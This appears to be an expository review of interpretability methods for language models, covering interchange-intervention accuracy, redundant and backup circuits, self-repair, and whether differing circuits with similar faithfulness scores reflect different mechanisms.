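| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
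| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, with no blur | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every place | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A guess that spreads the probability equally over all 20 places averages 0.50, so the combined model's average of 0.95 doesn't mean that it predicts 95% of the answers correctly. The purely positional model averages 0.44, less than the equal guess, because it puts all its probability on one place and is often wrong.

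Overfitting is probably not a serious problem. The combined model has only 44 adjustable numbers. The researchers fitted them on 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and held out 15% for the final test. But each of the 8,000 results is an average over 150 swaps, so a good fit is weak evidence about individual prompts.

The researchers designed these swaps so that the three mechanisms would point to different items. On an ordinary prompt, all three point to the same item. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the item they both pointed to. So even if two hypotheses never succeed on the same swap, the mechanisms they describe may support each other on ordinary prompts.

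Li and colleagues tested the positional hypothesis again in Gemma-2-2B, on 512 prompts with ten groups each. The interchangeability graph had a density of 24%, so the IIA must have been between 24% and 62%, depending on how many of the other pairs succeeded in one direction. The search didn't use the list positions, but it found a set of prompts, most of which ask about the first three positions or the last one.

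This group is much better evidence than some of the groups in the logic task. If its questions are spread evenly over the four places, three quarters of the swaps should change the answer, and the model has ten people to choose from.

### Groups that share one answer

The same method gives a more doubtful result for facts about cities. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that represents which language people speak in a city, using prompts such as "People in Paris speak". They trained the subspace with a version of DAS that rewards a swap for changing the language but penalises it for changing other facts, such as the city's country or time zone. The IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%.

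The search then found two dense groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that the subspace separates a few major languages but loses finer distinctions.

However, if both cities in a pair are English-speaking, the predicted answer is "English" before and after the swap. A subspace that has no effect at all would pass that test. Suppose 30% of the cities speak English, 20% speak Spanish, and ten other languages have 5% each. For a subspace with no effect, the IIA is the chance that two random cities share a language:

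0.3² + 0.2² + 10 × 0.05² = 15.5%.

Within the English and Spanish groups, it would be 100%. These percentages are made up, but they show that we could expect about 14.3% overall and 98% within groups if the subspace did nothing. We could conclude that the subspace carries any information about language only if swaps between English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities changed the answer, and most of those swaps fail.

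Geiger and colleagues had already guarded against this in their 2020 study of BERT. They hypothesized that one location stores which of two words, such as "dog" and "pug", is more general. They ran about 7 million swaps, one for every ordered pair of 2,678 examples, and found four groups of examples without errors, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. Each group contained many pairs for which the swap changed the model's answer.

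They also calculated that if swaps affected the answers at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be less than 10⁻⁸. The variable has two values, each found in half the examples, so even a location with no effect would give a perfect group of 1,339. Only the requirement that some swaps change the answer rules that group out, so the comparison with chance wouldn't have been enough by itself.

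Having different answers in a group isn't enough either. One of the false rival's cliques from the start of this section contains inputs with both answers, but none of its swaps changes anything. As with IIA, the remedy is to separately score the swaps that should change the answer, and to compare that score with the score for a site that has no effect.

### Groups chosen after the results

Even if the swaps do change the answers, a search through enough results will find some groups of inputs without errors by luck. If a hypothesis succeeds on a random half of all pairs of 64 inputs, the largest group in which every pair succeeds will usually have about eight members. If it succeeds on a random 90% of the pairs, the largest such group will usually have more than 20.

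Researchers can estimate this effect by shuffling the successes and failures among the pairs and rerunning the search. The groups from the real results should be clearly larger than those from the shuffled results. Shuffling doesn't reveal whether a site has no effect, so researchers need both checks.

Researchers can also test the groups on new inputs, but they need a rule for assigning each new input to a group. The greedy algorithm of Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger only lists each group's members, and they report no test on held-out inputs. For the 64 logical expressions, there are no other inputs to test. They may still have fitted their alignment to the same pairs they used to form the groups, since they trained it on 4,096 pairs, the number of ordered pairs of 64 inputs.

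Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. For the Gemma task, a simple rule accepts the first three places and the last. The new prompts it selected had an IIA of 90%. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features. The prompts it selected had an IIA of 98%. A classifier that accepts fewer inputs can more easily reach a high IIA, so the share of inputs it accepts matters too.

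For the cities, a classifier predicted the group correctly 90% of the time. This shows that the groups aren't accidental, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared answers. To predict the group, the classifier only has to recognise cities where people speak English or Spanish. Llama's activations could contain that information even if the subspace had no effect on the output.

Once researchers know where a hypothesis fails, they may want to run more tests there, which distorts the average. Suppose 60% of the questions are about the middle of a list, and the positional hypothesis is right on 20% of those and 98% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 51%. If a researcher raises the share of middle questions to 72%, the plain average falls to 42%.

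Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by how often that kind of test comes up in the original distribution, divided by how often it comes up in the new sample. Middle questions get a weight of 0.60/0.72 = 0.83 and the others 0.40/0.28 = 1.43, which brings the average back to 51%. To keep the weights from getting too large, Asiaee draws a fixed share of the tests from the original distribution. In the experiments with handwritten digits, this kind of sampling helped find failures, but it took 131 tests instead of 64 to confirm that one of the shrunken networks was at least 90% faithful.

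## Are two circuits redundant, or do they share the parts that matter?

Two circuits that each keep 80% of a behaviour may depend on the same few components, or they may be separate routes to the same answer. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the individual scores, so they have to test the circuits jointly.

### Seven runs instead of two

In four of the runs, we keep circuit A, circuit B, only the components they share, or both circuits, and ablate the rest. In the other three, we ablate only A, only B, or both. The table shows how each of four imaginary networks would perform in each run, as a percentage of its performance when intact.

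| | Keep A | Keep B | Keep shared parts | Keep both | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared core** | 80 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| **Redundancy** | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| **Complementary parts** | 80 | 80 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Interference** | 80 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

- With a shared core, the shared components contribute 75 points, each circuit's own parts add 5, and the rest of the network adds 15.
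- With redundancy, the circuits share nothing. Either one supplies 80 points, and having both adds no more.
- With complementary parts, the shared components contribute 60 points and each circuit's own parts add 20, so the two together beat either alone.
- With interference, the shared components contribute 100 points, but each circuit also has a component that subtracts 20, like the heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. The rest of the network adds 40.

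Both circuits score 80% in every row. Removing one circuit at a time identifies the redundant network, but it leaves 20% in each of the other three, so only the joint runs distinguish those three.

We need the removal runs as well as the keep runs. Suppose the circuits share a component that works only if A's own parts or B's own parts pass information to it. The keep runs then give 80, 80, 0 and 80, just as they would if the circuits were redundant. But removing A also removes the shared component, so performance falls to 20 instead of staying at 100.

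### AND, OR and the interaction term

Let Δ(X) be the performance lost when we remove X. The interaction term for two circuits is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

I(A, B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

For two components that produce a behaviour between them, there are three simple cases:

| How they combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
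|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| AND: both are necessary | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| Sum: each adds half | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Removing components one at a time misses the OR case, in which either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. Each component looks unimportant because the other can still produce the behaviour without it, but removing both stops the behaviour.

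If the circuits overlap, the formula counts the loss from their shared components twice. In the shared-core network, it gives 85 − 80 − 80 = −75, which looks like an AND. Removing only the shared components would lower the score by 75 points, and adding those 75 points back gives the correct interaction of 0.

Removing components in pairs can miss redundancy. If any one of three components can sustain a behaviour, removing two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The redundancy shows up only when all three are removed.

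Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER gate sums its inputs. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. Two searches may therefore return different circuits if each finds a different input to the same OR gate.

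They propose combining two kinds of search. One damages a clean run and finds all the AND inputs, while the other repairs a corrupted run and finds all the OR inputs. Both find the ADDER inputs. Across 30 random seeds, the combined method gave more consistent circuits. For one search method, it reduced the average disagreement between runs by about 90 edges in Mary-and-John circuits of 1,000 edges.

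Chen and colleagues also removed one or two edges leading into the same component of GPT-2 small. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, but this partly follows from how they sorted the edges. They labelled an edge OR if the repairing search found it and the damaging search didn't, so removing it alone was unlikely to matter much.

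The labels also depend on the two searches returning about the same number of edges. If one returns many more, some ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND or OR. But the functions of the heads give the labels some independent support. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions.

### Completeness and the backup heads

Redundancy was already a problem for the Mary-and-John circuit in 2022. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, but removing all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

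"Interpretability in the Wild" uses the name "backup name movers" for the eight heads with the strongest direct effect after the original name movers are removed. Four of them behave much like the original name movers even in the intact network. Two attend to both names equally, one attends mainly to the repeated name, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

Faithfulness can't reveal a missing backup, since a circuit without it may still do the task. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. Let F be the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the whole network. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

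|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, so that the circuit and the network respond alike to the same damage. Suppose a network runs two identical circuits and joins them with an OR. The first circuit is perfectly faithful by itself, but if K is that whole circuit, nothing is left of C while M still works.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested a sample. The scores were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But a search for the worst subsets found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit still left out something important.

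Completeness can also distinguish between circuits that are equally faithful. The smaller set of heads matched the full circuit's faithfulness but had no backup heads. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete, although the worst-case search gave similarly high scores for both circuits.

Their third test, minimality, checks that every head in the circuit matters. To allow for redundancy, it passes a head if removing it makes a difference once some other heads are gone. Every head passed, contributing at least 1% of the original logit difference. Shi and colleagues, who judged many of the circuit's edges unnecessary, removed edges from an otherwise complete circuit. A backup can pass the minimality test but fail theirs, because the components it backs up are still in place.

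### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for backups to develop, although it may still encourage them.

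One study used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

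Compensation of this kind is common but usually incomplete. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the model restored some of the effect lost to ablation, but a small, noticeable loss remained.

### Finding a backup that looks idle

A backup that does nothing until another component fails may be impossible to identify in the intact network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect. To tell them apart, we first have to remove the component that the backup replaces.

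Their method takes a known set of components S and measures the effect of removing each other component twice, once with S present and once with S removed. It ranks these candidates by how much their effect grows when S is removed. That change equals the sum of all interactions between the candidate and the members of S, including those among three or more components. With three heads in S, the sum covers seven interaction terms without measuring each one separately.

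Gong and colleagues tested this on the Mary-and-John task. Removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, a strongly positive interaction.

The method ranks a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method using only the intact network. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the original three heads rather than to damage in general.

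Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups also reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Incompleteness here was measured by the circuit's response to losing the name movers. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Some behaviours may have no compact backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in four models for a second circuit that represents whether something is alive. The researchers removed the first circuit and found almost no faithfulness in what remained. However, they seem to have ranked the remaining edges with scores from the intact network, where a dormant backup would look irrelevant. Rescoring the edges after the removal would be a stronger test.

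### Every subset of a small group

When a group of neurons is small enough, researchers can test every combination instead of searching. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for six neurons that help a model use "an" before a vowel. It scores each combination by the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, so lower is better.

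| Neurons left in place | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Neuron 1 only | 0.68 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 0.07 |
| The other four | 0.65 |
| Three of those four | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are enough on their own, but the other four can replace them fairly well. Removing the pair adds 0.59 to the divergence and removing the other four adds 0.01, but removing all six adds 4.50. By contrast, in a group that copies earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

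In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons for each of several questions. One was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. When Yavuz copied in the 12 neurons' activations from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, the model often preferred Simba. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

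| Model | Questions where the full group flips the answer | Of those, questions where disjoint subsets each flip it | Smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

So changing the answer rarely requires all 12 neurons, and often two subsets with no neurons in common can each change it. These subsets aren't redundant in the sense used here, because when patching the first changed the answer to Simba, the second still had its original activations and didn't keep the answer at Scar.

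Simple addition could explain much of the pattern. Suppose that no neuron is a backup for another, and that patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for Scar by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so two separate sets of five can each do it. If it starts at 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap.

Yavuz's results fit this fairly well. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained most of the variation between subsets. Disjoint flipping subsets were also more common when the preference was weak. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a starting preference below 4, but only 4 of the 13 others. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is only a suggestion for future work.

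Another of his experiments shows that a group of neurons can look important under one ablation and irrelevant under another. He chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, and they show no sign of carrying information about a particular city.

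The two tests don't always disagree so sharply. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares zero and mean ablation across 30 combinations of models and tasks, and finds correlations of at least 0.91 between the two measures of how necessary a circuit is. But a researcher who removes two circuits with zeros should still check whether the damage comes only from losing a constant part of their output.

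Yavuz's single-author study is small. He tested at most 11 multi-step questions per model, and no model had more than 1.7 billion parameters. He drew one random group per question and intervened only at the last token. He also chose neurons mainly for their individual effects, which would tend to exclude neurons that are redundant in the OR sense. He checked the disjoint subsets by comparing logits, without generating answers from them.

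### Is the backup in use before the ablation?

An ablation might create the redundancy it appears to find, because a backup that becomes active only when a researcher removes another component plays no part in normal operation. McGrath and colleagues found such backups puzzling because they protect the model against damage that never occurs when people use it. They speculated that training may sometimes break components, which would favour networks with backups.

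Removing the backup from the intact network doesn't answer the objection, because the behaviour survives whether the backup was idle or both circuits were working and either was enough on its own.

A better test is to remove A while freezing B's activations at their values from the intact run. The behaviour survives if B was already supplying enough of the answer, and fails if B has to change to compensate.

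In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact network, and 1.68 without the name movers. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight heads at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.7. So the backup heads' extra contribution matters, but most of the behaviour survived without it. Other components probably compensate too, including the heads that normally make the right name less likely.

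In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu question whether backups switch on at all. They argue that the apparent backup always responds to the main component, in proportion to its signal, and that removing the signal only makes this response visible.

They studied whether four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength λ. A value of 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much another component contributed to the right verdict and fitted a straight line:

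contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the main signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1. The component contributes 0 in the intact network (λ = 1), 1 when we remove the signal (λ = 0) and 2 when we reverse it (λ = −1). If we compared only the intact and ablated networks, the component would seem to have switched on. If we also tested λ = ½, it would contribute ½, as we would expect from a linear response.

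Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

Another explanation for the compensation is that ablation changes the scale of the residual stream. Transformers rescale this vector before they use it, so shrinking one contribution can magnify the others. Ahmad and colleagues found that this accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Gong and colleagues also held the scaling fixed, and the backup heads became easier to identify.

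The linear rule needs more testing. Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied one kind of verdict at a single token, and they chose components whose weights were connected with words for truth and falsehood. Their check at intermediate strengths is evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

If they are right, the backup is a working part of the intact network that partly opposes the main component, so calling it a spare copy is misleading. Removing both circuits can still show that each can sustain the behaviour without the other, which is what redundancy means here. To claim that the network normally uses both to produce its answer, a researcher needs evidence from the intact run, such as each circuit's direct contribution to the output or the result of freezing one while removing the other.

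## Are different circuits with similar scores different mechanisms?

Two circuits can keep the same share of a behaviour and have few edges in common. Researchers usually measure how much they share with the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share nothing.

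A low Jaccard index shows that two circuits differ in their parts. They may still compute the answer the same way, because the same procedure can run along different edges. A difference in size also lowers the index. If one circuit has 10 edges and another has 1,000, their index can't exceed 1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can list all the candidate explanations only for very small networks. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched for explanations in two ways:

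- **Parts first.** They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for logic gates that fit the activations of its neurons. They found 536 such readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

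One circuit can have several readings. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation is the number of them that are true, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5. Both readings fit the neuron's activations perfectly, and each is valid as long as the rest of the circuit has a reading that fits with it.

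When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the parts-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations per behaviour than their size suggests, but nobody can list all the explanations to check.

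These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms, because adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. The researchers also call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can hold the same variable in two places, in which case both explanations are true. The perfect alignments for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, but they may also involve different neurons and so predict the results of different swaps.

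### Searching for a circuit with different edges

After finding one circuit in a language model, a researcher can search for another that avoids its edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their method gives each edge an adjustable probability of belonging to the circuit. Training then reduces the sum of four penalties: for wrong answers, for a large circuit, for leaving the rest of the network able to do the task, and for reusing edges from earlier circuits. They set all edges outside the circuit to zero and call a circuit that still works under these conditions a sheaf.

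Two different circuits for the Mary-and-John task chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 edges and the other had 1,289, but they shared only 96, which gives a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about half as many, or 46 of the network's 32,491 edges. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, the index was between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate. The circuits shared a much larger proportion of their components than of their edges, so they differ mainly in how they connect the components.

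The team then repeated the search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. They take this as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core, but the results look more like evidence that they do. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and these shared 11 even though the search penalised reuse. By themselves, those 11 edges got more than 90% of the answers right.

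Chen, Jin and colleagues reduced the core further to just three edges, which lead from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. This circuit was right 86.7% of the time, probably because it counts names. Wang and colleagues had found that this head makes the names it attends to less likely. In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it presumably attends to every word equally. One name appears twice, so the head suppresses it more than the other. If this explanation is correct, the circuit uses a shortcut that bypasses the name movers, and its score is weak evidence of how the network normally does the task.

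The researchers argue that even these three edges aren't essential. When they barred the search from using them, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the whole task, but it did find good circuits when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. However, the split makes the task easier. The right name is always first in one group and always second in the other, so a circuit could succeed by choosing a fixed position.

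They also removed the edges from the otherwise intact network. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is surprising because the three edges form a single path, so cutting one already blocks it. Other paths that use these edges may explain the result, but this needs checking.

Some of the variety comes from a loose standard, since these circuits only have to score the right name above the other one. Using a different search method, the team compared a task-specific standard with a stricter one, which requires a circuit to reproduce the network's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The lowest Jaccard index between circuits from different runs was 6% under the task-specific standard and 34% under the stricter one.

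The circuit found also depends on arbitrary details of the search. ACDC, a widely used method, tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. The heads within a layer have no natural order, but testing them in a different order changed the circuit. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in every run.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen, Jin and colleagues also present a theorem to explain why such circuits exist. It assumes that edges have nearly additive effects on the logits, so that for a circuit C and a prompt x,

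logits of C = z(x) + Σ J_e(x) + a small error,

where z(x) is a reference set of logits, taken from the full network, and the sum adds up the effect J_e of each edge e in the circuit.

Suppose two circuits share very few edges but have almost the same total effect, and the full network's top logit always exceeds the next highest by at least γ. If each circuit's logits all differ from the network's by less than γ/2, both circuits give the same answers as the network. For example, if the gap is 3 and every logit changes by less than 1.5, the network's top answer still has the highest logit.

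The theorem assumes that two such sets exist, and the proof adds a counting argument that they do. The argument rounds each circuit's effects to the nearest point on a grid with one dimension for every logit on every prompt. If there are more circuits than grid points, at least two circuits must share a point. With enough additional circuits, some pair that shares a point will have few edges in common.

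The proof doesn't guarantee a matching pair of circuits for GPT-2 small. It counts one edge per attention head or MLP block, which gives 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Its upper limit on the number of grid points is at least 2 to the power of the number of dimensions. With two logits on each of 78 prompts, the grid has 156 dimensions, so this limit is already at least as large as the number of circuits. Matching pairs may still exist, because an edge often affects similar prompts in similar ways, which will leave many grid points empty.

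A larger problem is that two circuits at the same grid point resemble each other but needn't resemble the full network, so both could be wrong in the same way. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the circuits' logits stay close to the network's, which is most of what faithfulness means. It also requires the additive approximation to hold after about 96% of the edges are removed. The theorem therefore adds little to the experimental case for several faithful circuits.

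### Different words, same copying procedure

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their main task, a prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. Four conditions used words from different frequency ranges, from rare to common, and a fifth used a natural mixture. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

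The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency conditions had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. But circuits found using different sets of words from the same frequency range averaged only 0.39, so most of the difference was not due to word frequency.

A transfer test runs a circuit on inputs of a different kind from those used to find it. In the four larger models, circuits were on average 88% to 96% accurate on the kind of input used to find them and 86% to 95% accurate on other kinds. The one clear asymmetry was in the largest model, where circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges.

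To look for specialised edges, the researchers counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. The edges found in all five kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding the edges found in just one condition raised accuracy by 76 points in that condition and 73 points in the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. So edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words.

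The ratio of the two gains, which the researchers call transfer efficiency, was 97% in the largest model and 81% in the smallest. With a different ablation, which replaced activations with averages, the ratio fell to 66% in the largest model. The gains there were only 14 and 9 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

A larger core, made up of the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions, kept at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in models above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five conditions disproportionately involve previous-token heads and induction heads, which together carry out induction.

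In another test, the researchers swapped the whole residual stream at the last token between prompts from different conditions. In the four larger models, the output matched the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the stream may already contain the finished answer at the layer where they made the swap, regardless of how the network computed it.

### Can the tests detect two mechanisms?

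Failing to find a difference means little if the tests can't detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer when given another. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that the two procedures relied on different groups of components. The tests then detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

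Copying and memory are very different, so this success doesn't show that the tests would detect a subtle difference. For the Pythia models, the researchers estimate that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Their circuits also treat all token positions alike, so the researchers could miss mechanisms that differ only in the positions they use.

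The evaluation method can also hide differences between circuits. Suppose an attention head has edges to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and ablates the other 49. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the core common to all five conditions by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. Edge-level accuracy in the largest model was about 12%, so most of the source-level accuracy there came from the extra edges that source-level evaluation includes. If two circuits use mostly the same components but connect them differently, source-level evaluation may give them nearly the same score because it runs nearly the same circuit for both.

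### Different settings, different claims

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts who studied the same network would report the same thing, and comes to a much less reassuring conclusion. This matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic.

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task throughout. He varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted inputs, the evaluation metric, the threshold for a circuit's size, the prompt variant and the random seed. Of the 15,840 combinations he ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed his selection rule.

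A fixed program described each circuit by where in the network it mostly lies and how many components it uses. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different descriptions 73% of the time. The most common description was of a large circuit mostly in the early layers, followed by a small circuit mostly in the late layers.

Both statements could be true of the same network, although Mahale calls them contradictory. If a search ranked a few late edges highest and many early edges below them, its top 10 edges would support one statement and its top 10,000 the other. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. So size explains much of the disagreement, as Mahale acknowledges, but not all of it.

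Differences in size also explain much of the low overlap. The median Jaccard index was 4%, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. We can calculate from his table of sizes that one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of all pairs. The Jaccard index of such a pair can't exceed 4%, whichever edges the circuits contain.

To compare what the circuits do, Mahale recorded whether each one was right or wrong on each prompt. Two circuits agreed 60% of the time, but some of this agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

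κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts by chance. Kappa is 0 when observed agreement equals this chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Mahale's average kappa was 0.015. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and can't simply be different versions of one mechanism.

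However, many of these circuits hardly perform the task. About a third have only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits are right about 51% of the time. If a right answer means ranking the right name above the other one, that is about chance, and two sets of independent random answers will have a kappa near zero.

The selection rule explains how such circuits got in. More than half of the 7,561 circuits came from combinations that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output suffers when the selected part is removed. A set of edges can matter to the network in this way without being able to do the task alone. The rule kept 3,947 of 3,960 circuits under comprehensiveness, but only 877 of 3,960 under sufficiency, which measures how well the selected part works by itself.

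The larger circuits provide better evidence. Accuracy rose to 95%, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so even circuits that perform the task well tend to fail on different prompts. They may still use the same procedure, because each circuit may lack different minor edges and would then fail on the prompts where those edges matter.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

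| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models and main task | Five Pythia models, copying a word | GPT-2 small, Mary and John |
| What varies | The words in the prompts | The search, the ablation, the metric and other settings |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88% to 96% on average above 70M parameters | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Comparison of function | Average accuracy on other kinds of input | Right or wrong on each prompt, corrected for chance |
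| Conclusion | One mechanism with many circuits | No stable explanation across settings |

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and its settings fixed within each model, and varied something that shouldn't change the procedure. Mahale changed the method itself, including the criterion a circuit had to meet. Some of his circuits are sets of edges that damage the output when removed, while others are sets that can do the task alone. We shouldn't expect these to be the same edges, even if the network has only one mechanism.

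Their results on individual prompts may not disagree. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agree on whether an example is answered correctly in 78% to 93% of cases. At average accuracies of 88% to 96%, circuits with unrelated errors would agree in 79% to 92% of cases, so the kappa for the reported pairs may also be close to zero. The high agreement isn't evidence for one mechanism, although the transfer tests and the shared core still are.

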